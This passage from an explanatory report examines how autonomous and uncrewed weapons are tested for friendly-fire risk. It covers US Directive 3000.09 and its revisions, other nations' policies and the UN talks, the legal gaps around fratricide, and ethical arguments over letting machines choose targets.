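Many range trials also use stand-ins for the enemy. The YFQ-42A recently fired a missile from its internal weapons bay at a digital target over the Mojave Desert (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*). DARPA has had four robotic ground vehicles detect, track and engage simulated threats (Tom's Hardware, *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*). A shot at a digital target can show that the missile leaves the bay cleanly, but not whether the sensors would misidentify a real aircraft.

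Testing of teamwork between pilots and uncrewed jets is at an early stage. In October 2026 the Air Force reported that an F-22 pilot had given high-level directions to Anduril's uncrewed jet in flight (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*). Taking directions in flight is a necessary first step, but an air battle involving both friendly and hostile jets would be much harder.

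The April crash was a useful test result. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the programme, said in Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight* that it supported the Air Force's decision to accept "acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk". He has a point, since the same fault could have killed someone if it had first appeared beside a crewed fighter. But fixing one fault gives little indication of how many remain. Scanlon (2026) reports in *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* that the Air Force awarded its first production contracts on or shortly before 18 June, about four weeks after the YFQ-42A resumed flying. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* reports that the autopilot is separate from the mission software that turns a pilot's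 directions into manoeuvres. The crash and repair therefore provide no evidence about how the mission software behaves near friendly aircraft.

Exercises with troops reveal problems that engineers don't create on a range. In August 2026 soldiers at Fort Bragg tried using uncrewed systems to help breach obstacles, according to Oliverio's *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026). In July the Army had sent more than 8,500 soldiers to Fort Irwin in the Mojave for ten days against a trained opposing force. DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026) reports that some of their drones overheated, and soldiers draped T-shirts soaked in ice water over hot equipment. Other drones had trouble keeping a connection over ridges higher than those near the soldiers' base in Colorado. Jammers disrupted the video until operators flew higher. Anduril said its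 Bolt-M attack drone was linked to the Army's new command network, but none of the soldiers the reporters interviewed said their drones were on it. Drones that aren't on the network can't receive the positions of friendly troops through it.

The exercise was much less useful for measuring reliability. The manufacturers' staff had to stay out of the training area, and one company said the operators had received very little training. This made it hard to tell operator mistakes from malfunctions. One soldier reported a 30-second delay with a drone made by Teledyne FLIR, and the company's spokesperson called the complaint "suspect". An engineer estimating the drone's failure rate needs to know who was right, though a delay is just as dangerous to nearby troops whether the operator or the drone causes it. The Army's test command focused on the network and had no results to share by August. DefenseScoop's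 account doesn't include a count of simulated friendly fire incidents.

In adversarial testing, a team deliberately tries to jam, deceive or hack the system. *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* (Borgeson, 2026) describes how the Army did this to its command network at Fort Irwin. Such a team can find in days a weakness that random trials might never reach, but it can't produce a failure rate, because it picks the hardest cases on purpose. It will also miss any trick that nobody on the team thinks of, and a real enemy may have years to look for one and captured weapons to practise on.

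Monitoring after fielding is the only likely source of data from 50,000 real engagements. It can reveal faults too rare for any test to find, but somebody may have to get hurt first. Close calls often go unrecorded, and an attack drone usually destroys its own logs. Evidence also accumulates slowly. Suppose tests suggested a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 but the real rate is 1 in 1,000. One failure in the first 1,000 engagements would be typical, but even if the tests had been right, there would be almost a 10% chance of at least one. Commanders would have to decide whether to ground the fleet with very little evidence that the tests were wrong.

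### A smaller test office

In the United States, an independent Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, checks whether such tests are realistic. Congress created it in 1983 after the M16 rifle malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed its tests. The office is also responsible for setting standards for the data that armed forces collect on autonomous weapons in service.

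On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts that took the office from 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30 (Breaking Defense, *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, 2026). Hegseth said that a review had found redundant work and that the changes would save $300 million a year. Unnamed sources cited in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) said another reason was the office's plan to oversee testing of Golden Dome, the administration's proposed missile shield.

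*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a study of the cuts by Congress's auditor, the GAO, found that the remaining staff had more programmes than they could handle, some of them in fields they didn't know. They also lost access to test data for about two months when a support contract ended. CBS News reported that the president of the contractor, the nonprofit Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), told employees that the Pentagon was "terminating all IDA tasks" for the office.

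The office has since recovered some posts, and GAO's breakdown adds up to 45 in January 2026. The air warfare team fell from 14 posts before the cuts to four, then rose to six. The land warfare team fell from 19 to four, then rose to five. Those teams presumably cover most of the machines that will work beside pilots and infantry.

The number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. The fall overstates the loss of scrutiny, because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged some of the programmes. The gap may be bigger among fast-track programmes, which bypass some of the usual steps. In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 of these, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), and its staff feared that the services could use the fast track to avoid tests.

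The results are also harder for outsiders to find. On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), an advocacy group. POGO found that the files were still on the website on 17 August, which seems inconsistent with the Pentagon's explanation that the removal would improve operational security. In a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026), two Democratic members of Congress asked Hegseth to restore the reports and reverse the cuts. They noted that the 2026 defence act requires him to request enough money for the office to do its job. They also wrote that the Pentagon had acted on none of the 13 recommendations in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), which called for updated test policies.

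The office's own staff, who have an interest in keeping it large, warn that troops may receive weapons with undocumented flaws. But its loss of capacity is well documented, and a defect that a smaller office misses may first show up in combat.

### Accidents nobody foresaw

If the sociologist Charles Perrow was right, more testers would still not find every fault. He argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however careful people are. These systems are complex, so their parts interact in ways nobody can fully predict. They are also tightly coupled, meaning each step triggers the next so quickly or rigidly that a small fault spreads before anyone understands it. The Patriot launch that killed an F/A-18 pilot in 2003 fits this description. Radio interference, an ambiguous order, an automatic mode and a missile with its own seeker combined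 within moments, and none of them alone would have killed the pilot.

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, applies the theory to autonomous weapons. He assumes that the weapon works properly under most conditions, so his argument doesn't depend on poor software. Testing and better design can make accidents rarer, he writes, but a complex weapon has too many possible interactions for anyone to check them all. He therefore looks at how much damage a weapon could do before a person corrects it:

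mistaken attacks ≈ attacks per minute × minutes until someone stops it × number of weapons with the fault.

If an autonomous weapon attacks a wrong target every 10 seconds and its operator needs a minute to stop it, it makes six mistaken attacks. Fifty weapons with the same fault make 300. If nobody can intervene, each weapon continues until it runs out of ammunition. An alert operator can stop a semi-autonomous weapon after its first mistake. Scharre's greatest worry is "mass fratricide", in which many weapons attack their own side at once.

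An average failure rate can hide the risk of many failures at once. A fleet that causes five separate friendly-fire incidents in every war has the same average as one that usually causes none but has a 1-in-20 chance per war of a shared fault that causes 100. Testers would struggle to tell the two fleets apart because the condition that triggers the shared fault may never come up in a trial.

People can also repeat an error, as the A-10 pilots did at Nasiriyah. A person in the loop stops the repetition only after learning that something is wrong. The theory also predicts that accidents will happen but not how often, which matters because an army could reasonably accept one a century but not one a month. Scharre himself accepts that the risks of very simple autonomous weapons may be manageable in limited, controlled settings.

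Other researchers have studied high-reliability organisations, which run dangerous systems with remarkably few accidents. In the 1980s Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts watched crews on American aircraft carriers, where many of the sailors are very young and work around jets, fuel and bombs on a small deck. They found constant practice, overlapping checks and a rule that even the most junior sailor can halt flight operations on seeing a danger.

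The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, is perhaps the best evidence for their view. The Navy set it up in 1963 after the submarine Thresher sank with 129 people aboard. It requires documented proof that the parts for keeping water out and returning the submarine to the surface are sound. From 1915 to 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, about one every three years. It has lost no SUBSAFE-certified submarine since. The Scorpion, which sank in 1968, was not certified.

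Nuclear weapons have a less reassuring record. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories and found many more close calls in the American arsenal than the optimists would have expected, though none led to an accidental nuclear explosion.

War removes several of the conditions that made carriers and submarines safe. A deck crew launches and lands aircraft daily and sees at once when something goes wrong, while the crew of an autonomous weapon may rarely see it attack anything before a war begins. A submarine's valves only have to keep out seawater, but an autonomous weapon faces an enemy who can change tactics to defeat it. The Navy can also keep a submarine in port until it is certified, whereas an army under attack may not be able to wait for its weapons to be certified.

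Even the Navy's good habits can weaken in combat, as they did aboard the cruiser Gettysburg. The carrier in its strike group, the Harry S. Truman, lost two more jets in deck accidents during the same deployment. One went overboard while the crew was towing it, and the other fell into the sea after the gear that stops landing aircraft failed. But the safety culture didn't collapse, since the carrier launched and recovered aircraft for months under threat of attack.

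The SUBSAFE approach probably suits an armed robot's interlocks and abort switches better than its target recognition. Interlocks and abort switches have fixed functions that inspectors can check, much like a submarine's valves. The reliability of target recognition depends on what the enemy does next, so a certificate for it would go out of date much faster.

### What should a weapon be compared with?

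Perfection is not a usable benchmark. Crewed weapons aren't perfect either, and no test could show that a weapon never fails, because the bound of 3/*n* stays above zero however large *n* is.

A fairer comparison is with a trained person in the same conditions. Testers would need to give the person and the machine the same scenes, sensor data and time limits, and count the friends each correctly leaves alone as well as those each attacks. The result would depend heavily on the person chosen. A program that identified aircraft slightly better than the civilians whom Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested would still do clearly worse than their West Point cadets.

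The comparison also takes many trials. Suppose people mistake 2% of friendly vehicles for targets and a machine mistakes 1%. Testers would have to show the people and the machine about 2,300 friendly vehicles each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. If the rates were 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, they would have to show each about 47,000. Running that many trials with trained crews would be expensive, and the crews' performance would change as they got tired or bored.

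Soldiers will usually fight with the machine rather than be replaced by it, so the most relevant comparison is between a unit with the machine and a similar unit without it. Separate tests of the person and the machine can't make this comparison, because a good operator with a good classifier could still make a poor team. The students in Holbrook's experiment, for example, became less accurate after a robot disagreed with them.

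This benchmark can also favour a weapon that causes more friendly fire. Suppose a unit without robots loses 20 soldiers to the enemy and one to friendly fire, while a similar unit with robots loses 10 to the enemy and two to friendly fire. The robots have doubled the friendly-fire deaths but cut total deaths from 21 to 12. Testers would need to record both kinds of loss, and whether the units completed their missions.

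Such data are very hard to get. An exercise the size of Fort Irwin's involves thousands of soldiers, but they all face the same heat, terrain and opposing force, so it may count as little more than one trial when comparing whole units. Armies will probably have to estimate error rates from smaller tests and use exercises mainly to look for problems in how people and machines work together. They would also need to record how many friendly troops each error hits.

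## What do governments require of failsafes and human control?

No test can show that a weapon will never attack its own side, so governments have to decide what the weapon must do when something fails and who may accept the remaining risk. The United States has published the most detailed rules, mainly in Directive 3000.09, an internal policy that the Pentagon can rewrite without a vote in Congress.

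### Finish, stop or ask

The Department of Defense requires enough testing to give "sufficient confidence" that an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon will complete each engagement within the time and area its commander and operator intend. If the weapon can't do so, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing.

The rule takes effect only when a drone can't stay within its limits. If the drone has also lost its link, it can't ask anyone, so it would have to stop. Suppose a commander sends an autonomous drone to attack vehicles in an area five kilometres across for 30 minutes, and jamming cuts the link after 10. The drone is still within both limits and may go on attacking for another 20 minutes. Friendly vehicles moving at 10 metres a second could cover 12 kilometres in that time, more than enough to cross the area. The commander could prevent this by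 making a working link a condition for attacking, but the directive doesn't require it.

The directive counts jamming, spoofing and "faulty human-machine interaction" among the causes of failure. Designers are therefore supposed to plan for jamming, and can't dismiss a friendly-fire incident it causes as the enemy's doing. If a confusing screen leads an operator to approve a strike on a friendly vehicle, that also counts as a failure of the weapon system.

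The directive calls for an acceptable level of unintended engagements, not the lowest possible one, but gives no figure for that level. One programme could therefore accept an error rate 100 times as high as another's without breaking any rule in the text. The directive lists minimum thresholds of risk and reliability among the research priorities that a senior official must oversee.

### The senior review

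Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research before formal development and the under secretary for acquisition before entry into service.

Before development, they must verify that the design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and includes the finish, stop or ask rule, and that plans exist for realistic tests. They must also check that the weapon's design and intended use account for "risks to non-targets", which would include friendly troops. Before fielding, they look for evidence that operators understand the weapon and can switch its functions off, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves.

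The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from this review. The first is semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously. The second is operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed vehicles, ships or bases against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target only equipment. A similar exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. The fourth is autonomous weapons that use non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment.

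A Patriot battery guarding an air base in automatic mode appears to fit the exemption for base defence. The exemption's limit to equipment targets would not have saved the F/A-18 pilot in 2003, because a fighter jet counts as equipment even with a pilot inside. The exemption makes some sense, because these weapons protect people from attacks too fast for case-by-case approval, and they still need testing and a legal review. But it can exempt the type of weapon with the best-documented record of friendly fire from the Pentagon's most senior check.

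The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles matters even more to human-robot teams. An automatic gun that protects a supply robot could qualify, although the robot may be driving among infantry. Those soldiers may be in the gun's line of fire even if it is meant to shoot only at drones.

It is unclear how often the review has happened. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Either no programme met the criteria, or those that did received waivers. When asked again after the 2023 update, the Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on reviews of particular weapons.

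The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". The directive doesn't define urgency or say when a waiver expires. Weapons needed urgently are likely to have had the least testing, though this leeway is understandable in a war, when a delay can also lead to deaths.

### What happened to the rule on lost communications?

The Department of Defense's original 2012 directive explicitly required that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles be designed so that, if communications failed or got worse, they would not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already chosen. The 2023 text omits this requirement and contains no direct replacement.

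| | 2012 directive | 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| What testing must achieve | "Ensure" that the weapon works as anticipated | Give "sufficient confidence" that it does |
| Semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle after link loss | Must not select new targets | No specific rule |
| Operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles | Need the senior review | Exempt if they target only equipment |
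| Risks to non-targets | No separate check | Reviewers must verify that the design and intended use account for them |
| Waiver of the legal review | Not allowed | No express exception, though another paragraph still requires legal reviews |

When the Pentagon announced the new text, it cited changes in the department and the world, and a routine requirement to update its directives. The announcement didn't explain why the Pentagon removed the rule, and no official explanation seems to be public.

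The drafters may have thought the sentence redundant, because a semi-autonomous weapon is by definition meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected. A drone designed to start choosing its own targets when it loses its link is an autonomous weapon and normally needs the senior review. The rule was also never an absolute ban, since senior officials could approve such a drone under the 2012 text.

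Even so, the old sentence gave engineers a requirement they could test by cutting the link and watching whether the weapon picked a new target. The definition doesn't, because it depends on what the weapon is intended to do, and people can disagree about that, as the debate over "specific target groups" shows. The 2023 directive does forbid commanders to use or modify a weapon in a way that would need senior approval it hasn't received. An officer who switches a semi-autonomous drone to an autonomous mode because of jamming could therefore be breaking policy, but the policy doesn't require the drone's software to block the switch.

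### The overdue revision

In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September, but no new version was public by early December, so we cannot tell what the Pentagon has changed, if anything. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex on sensitive issues, so some of the rules may stay secret.

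The memorandum requires military AI to be reliable and controllable, among other things. Its definition of reliability is close to the usual engineering one, which is that a system works as required under given conditions. Controllability means that people can observe what a system does and its results, and can correct it when necessary. How strict this standard is depends on when correction must be possible. If people must be able to correct a drone during an attack, a drone that flies without a communications link isn't controllable. If they may correct it afterwards, it would be enough to study the wreckage and fix the software before the next launch, although that would be too late for a patrol the drone had already hit.

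Another clause affects who can operate a failsafe. The Pentagon must ensure that no company can disable or substantially change an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects a unit from losing its drones during a battle because of a dispute with a supplier. But if the supplier discovers that a software update makes the drones attack friendly vehicles, it will need the government's approval to ground them, even if some are already in the air.

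The memorandum calls for both eliminating "unnecessary barriers" to rapid use of AI and rigorous testing, and the revised directive will have to specify which takes priority when they conflict. Senator Gallego warned about a hurried rewrite. He also warned that an enemy might trick an American weapon into hitting allied troops or civilians, in the hope that the host country would then close its bases to US forces.

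### What Congress knows and what it may require

The Pentagon must tell Congress about any change to the directive within 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Congress has also required the Pentagon to give notice of waivers and to report each year on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. These duties make it harder to waive the review quietly, but they don't give Congress a veto, and the soldiers who will work beside the weapons may never see the reports.

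A Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would go further and write the senior review into law, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The bill would require autonomous weapons to have a way for people to supervise and stop them, a failsafe that allows manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. It would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

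The repository could be especially useful for preventing friendly fire, because armed forces rarely publish how often a weapon nearly hits friendly forces. The manual-control requirement would be hard to meet for a drone that flies without a radio. Congress would have to exempt such drones, forbid them, or accept a much weaker definition of control. Liang notes that the House version is less specific and leaves more decisions to the Pentagon. Congress had not finished the bill by early December. The Senate draft also assigns much of the checking to the Pentagon's independent test office, whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

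The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that planners want to send the president a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027 and to begin operations by 1 October. Such a command needs a law, but according to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

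One headquarters could reduce friendly fire by giving every service's drones the same identification signals and lost-link behaviour. A pilot would then know what an Army drone does when it is jammed. But the mission statement quoted in the memo is about building cheap drones quickly and adapting them, and doesn't mention safety. If the command both buys the drones and is responsible for how many reach the front, it will have reasons to ask for waivers, so it will matter that the officials who grant them are outside the command.

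### British, NATO, Russian and Chinese policy

British policy is less detailed. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the Ministry of Defence requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People may supervise the weapon in real time or only set its limits before launch. The ministry left the choice open because a ship's missile defence and a drone over a city need different kinds of control. A House of Lords committee argued in *Proceed with Caution* (2023) that Britain needed a working definition of an autonomous weapon, but the government declined to adopt one. Without a definition, engineers have difficulty telling when the stricter requirements apply.

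NATO adopted six principles for military AI in 2021. One of them, governability, calls for the ability to detect unintended behaviour and to disengage or switch off a system that shows it. The principles are not legally binding, and each member applies them in its own way. NATO's technical standard for Mode 5 identification friend or foe (IFF) probably does more to prevent friendly fire, because technicians can check whether a British jet answers an American ship's challenge. There seems to be no comparable common rule for what an armed robot does after losing its communications link. In a mixed unit, a British platoon might expect an American robot to stop when it is actually programmed to drive back.

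Russia has told the UN talks that existing law is enough and that each state should decide for itself how people control its weapons. Its papers list possible means of control, including better reliability, limits on targets, time and area, and the ability of an operator to step in and shut a weapon down. This stated policy closely resembles the American approach. However, the Molniya drones that Ukrainian investigators examined after the Zaporizhzhia attacks had no antenna through which an operator could have intervened. Either Moscow considers limits set before launch sufficient or its stated policy doesn't constrain its forces much. Russia publishes too little about its internal safety rules to tell which.

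China's position sounds stricter than it is. In papers for the UN talks in 2018 and 2022, it described unacceptable weapons as those that are lethal, work without any human involvement from start to finish, can't be stopped once they are running, kill indiscriminately, and learn to go beyond what people expected of them. If a weapon must have all five features to count, almost no weapon would qualify. Adding a working off switch would exclude a weapon, even if the switch depended on a radio that an enemy could jam. China has published little about how its armed forces test such weapons or what they must do if the communications link is lost, so its diplomatic papers are weak evidence of what Chinese soldiers can rely on.

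### The UN talks

Governments have been discussing these weapons at the UN in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement.

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments agreed to start developing international rules. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text. Governments left open whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

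The text might resemble a report that participants in the earlier talks agreed on in 2023. Under that report, states should, where necessary, limit a weapon's types of targets and how long, where and on what scale it operates. They should also train its operators. The Pentagon already requires something similar, so such a text might change little for American forces. It could matter more for countries with no published rules.

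The talks are mainly about compliance with the law of war. Limiting the area where a drone can operate could keep it away from friendly infantry as well as from a village, but a commander could comply by choosing an area with no civilians and still send the drone where an allied platoon was fighting.

### Why the law of war does not cover friendly fire

The law of war protects civilians and fighters who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, but it has no direct rule against hitting one's own troops by mistake. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that the United States has signed but not ratified, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that their targets are not civilian. A classifier that reliably tells tanks from buses would do much to meet that duty, even if it couldn't tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. If it sent a drone against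 10 enemy tanks and 90 friendly ones, the attack could be catastrophic for the army without harming any civilians.

Legal reviews of new weapons have the same gap. The protocol requires states to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law. A weapon that is too dangerous to stand next to can still pass that review, so separate safety engineers would have to block it.

International courts have not filled the gap either. The International Criminal Court ruled in 2017 that a commander could face trial for the rape and sexual slavery of members of his own armed group, but that case concerned deliberate abuse. Under the international law doctrine of "command responsibility", commanders are liable for crimes by their subordinates that they failed to prevent or punish. Firing at a friendly jet in the honest belief that it is an enemy missile is not normally a war crime, so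 the doctrine would not normally make the commander liable.

Soldiers therefore depend on their own country's rules. The American directive covers them because an unintended engagement includes force against anyone the commander did not mean to target. The people who authorise or operate a weapon must also follow weapon safety rules meant to prevent unintended deaths on any side. Officers who ignore these rules can face military discipline.

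In practice, punishment has often been light. After the 1994 Black Hawk shootdown, the Air Force court-martialed one officer, who was acquitted. In 2002 an American F-16 pilot bombed Canadian soldiers in Afghanistan, killing four. The Air Force first charged him with involuntary manslaughter but eventually reprimanded him and took $5,672 from his pay. A case involving an autonomous weapon would be harder to prosecute because nobody chose the target. The prosecutor would have to show that someone was careless in launching the weapon or setting its limits.

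Families have had mixed success in the courts. In March 2003 a British Challenger 2 tank fired on another near Basra and killed two of its crew. Relatives argued that the Ministry of Defence should have provided better identification equipment and training. The ministry replied that courts should not judge combat decisions, but in 2013 the UK Supreme Court let the claims proceed because they concerned equipment and training decisions made far from the battle. It did not rule on whether the ministry had been negligent. By the same reasoning, courts might also hear claims over a decision to buy a robot without a reliable abort function.

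American families have much less chance in court. The US Supreme Court ruled in *Feres v. United States* (1950) that service members can't sue the government for injuries that arise from their service. Suing the manufacturer is difficult too. After a missile from an American A-10 killed Marines in the 1991 Gulf War, relatives of six of them sued its maker, Hughes Aircraft, claiming the missile was defective. A federal court dismissed the case in 1993. Judges have good reasons not to second-guess combat, but this leaves a weapon's buyer and maker under little legal pressure to prevent friendly fire.

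The remaining protection for soldiers is their own army's self-interest. An army that kills its own soldiers loses strength and trust, which may be why no government has pressed for a treaty rule. But a commander may accept more friendly fire if a weapon reduces total losses, and the soldiers next to the weapon face most of that extra risk. Allied troops have even less protection, because the commander who releases the weapon doesn't answer to their government. In a 1951 agreement on forces stationed in each other's countries, NATO members also waived their claims against one another for service members killed on duty. An ally that loses soldiers to an American drone may have to rely on diplomatic pressure, such as threatening to close its bases to American forces.

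## Should machines be allowed to decide whom to kill?

A weapon could meet every requirement in Directive 3000.09 and still be wrong to use. Some objections to letting machines choose targets would no longer apply if engineers built a good enough machine. Others would apply even to a machine that never hit the wrong target, and a few would get stronger as machines improved.

### The case for delegation

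The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known argument for allowing it in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). Soldiers sometimes kill the wrong people because they are frightened, angry or grieving, or because they think they must shoot first to survive. A robot has no life to protect, so it can hold fire until it is sure. If it also followed the law of war at least as well as a soldier does, Arkin argues, it would kill fewer people wrongly. He partly blames the Vincennes shootdown on people seeing what they expected to see, a mistake a machine might avoid.

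A remote-controlled robot has no life to protect either, and its operator may be kilometres from the fighting. Much of Arkin's argument therefore supports removing soldiers from the line of fire, which is possible while people still decide whom to kill. Remote operators still get tired and angry, so autonomy might help, but any benefit would have to appear in measured error rates. A machine also feels no pity. Soldiers sometimes refuse unlawful orders, but a drone given an unlawful list of targets would attack them all.

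Robots can spare soldiers from danger, and the philosopher Bradley Strawser argued in *Moral Predators* (2010) that commanders must not expose soldiers to risks that serve no purpose. That principle is hard to dispute, but remote control already removes most of the risk without letting machines decide whom to kill. Autonomy reduces the remaining risk mainly by letting armies station fewer drone operators near the front, where they are targets.

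Speed and jamming are better arguments for autonomy, because remote control fails under these conditions. If a missile arrives faster than anyone can judge it, a defender who waits for a person to decide may die. Few critics object to automatic guns that shoot at missiles. The argument from speed is weaker for attacks, since the attacker usually chooses when to begin. And if both sides automate to gain speed, neither gains much of an advantage, and people on both sides lose the time they would need to stop a mistaken exchange of fire.

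One argument for autonomous targeting is that a country under invasion may do what it must to avoid defeat. If its drones are useless without a link to an operator and the enemy can jam every link, it may have to let them choose targets. Critics can reply that fibre-optic cables, or software that locks on to a target an operator has picked, would provide much of the benefit of full autonomy. Neither Russia nor Ukraine has published the data needed to determine how much of that benefit these alternatives would provide, or how many more wrong targets fully autonomous drones would attack.

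### Objections that better engineering could answer

Critics' most practical objection is that machines are bad at judging context. The law of war requires attackers to tell fighters from civilians and to weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage. A man with a rifle may be guarding sheep, and a soldier walking towards a robot may be trying to surrender. If machines misjudge such scenes more often than people do, letting them decide will lead to more wrongful killings.

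A military can avoid many hard cases by using the weapon only where judgement is easy, such as against submarines in the open sea. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, a leading critic of autonomous weapons, says in *Robots and respect* (2016) that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than other critics have admitted. Software has also improved greatly since most of this literature appeared. The dispute is now less about whether a program can interpret a complicated scene at all than about how often it gets one wrong in war, which is again a problem of testing.

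A program's judgments about civilian harm may be harder to test than its ability to recognise targets. Testers can check whether it recognised a tank, but experienced officers disagree about how many civilian deaths would be excessive for destroying one. Without an agreed answer, nobody can measure how often the program gets this judgment wrong.

The second practical objection is that machines repeat their mistakes, which could lead to what Scharre calls "mass fratricide". Engineers can limit the damage by capping the number of attacks each weapon can make before a person checks the results. If 50 drones can each attack only once, a shared fault causes at most 50 mistaken attacks, compared with 300 if each can attack six times. Drones that blow themselves up on impact can attack only once anyway. For reusable weapons, a commander in a hard fight may not accept the cap, particularly if jamming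 would prevent anyone from lifting it.

### Who is responsible?

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, and asks who should be tried for the war crime. The programmers may have warned that the machine could act unpredictably, and by design they don't control its choices. The commander ordered the mission but didn't choose that target. Punishing the machine makes no sense because it can't suffer. Sparrow argues that a war is just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. Since nobody can be in this case, he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. Improving their accuracy would not settle this argument.

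Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies that armies solved this problem long ago with the chain of command, which spreads responsibility across ranks. A general is partly responsible for a private's conduct without choosing each of the private's targets. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, explain that the June 2026 US presidential memorandum also places accountability for military AI in the chain of command. Horowitz welcomes this but doubts that it will work unless the people enforcing it respect institutional checks.

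The philosopher Michael Robillard goes further in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* and denies that autonomous weapons are wrong in principle. One argument for this view depends on whether the machine really decides anything. If it does, perhaps people should hold it responsible. Otherwise it is a tool, and the people who built and launched it are responsible, as they are for a missile. The drones now in use, which match camera images against learned patterns, look much more like tools than like Sparrow's imagined aircraft.

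Sparrow's premise is that someone must *justly* be responsible, so an army can't satisfy it merely by naming an officer to take the blame. Suppose a commander followed every procedure, the tests were honest, and the weapon still hit a friendly vehicle because it misidentifies one in 10,000. Nobody did anything blameworthy, but the same is true when a well-made shell has a rare fault and falls short, and few people conclude that artillery is immoral. Sparrow's defenders need to show why a machine's selection of the wrong target differs morally from a faulty fuze. Their most promising answer is probably that the weapon's makers intended to give the machine the choice of target, whereas the fuze's makers were trying to eliminate faults.

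### Dignity

*On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), by the philosopher Peter Asaro, compares the decision to kill with a court's judgement. Asaro argues that killing someone is justified only if a person who can grasp what a death means has considered the reasons for it. A machine can't do that, so in his view any killing it decides on is arbitrary, even if the target was lawful and the aim perfect. Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, similarly wrote in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council that machines "lack morality and mortality" and should not have the power of life and death over people. He also accepted that robots would not act out of revenge or panic.

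Soldiers already kill people with very little thought about them as individuals. A gunner who shells a grid square doesn't know who is there. Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves, in a reply to Sparrow also called *Robots and Respect* (2016), argue that using autonomous weapons is not really different from using accepted ones in the respect it shows an enemy. If they are right, the dignity argument either condemns much of modern warfare too or fails to condemn autonomous weapons.

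In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow concedes that the idea of weapons that are evil in themselves has weaker foundations than critics have sometimes claimed, but he still thinks they are strong enough to support a ban. The argument depends largely on whether the killer is the robot or the person who launched it. If it is the robot, no human has faced the victim's humanity, but if the robot is only the means, the person who launched it can show respect or contempt, as an artillery officer can.

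### Cheaper wars

Leaders hesitate to start wars partly because voters dislike seeing their own soldiers die. Robots would reduce those deaths, so leaders might go to war more often. Suppose a country would otherwise fight two wars in a generation, each killing 1,000 of its soldiers and 2,000 civilians. With robots, it loses 400 soldiers per war but fights three wars. Its military deaths fall from 2,000 to 1,200, but civilian deaths rise from 4,000 to 6,000, and total deaths rise by a fifth.

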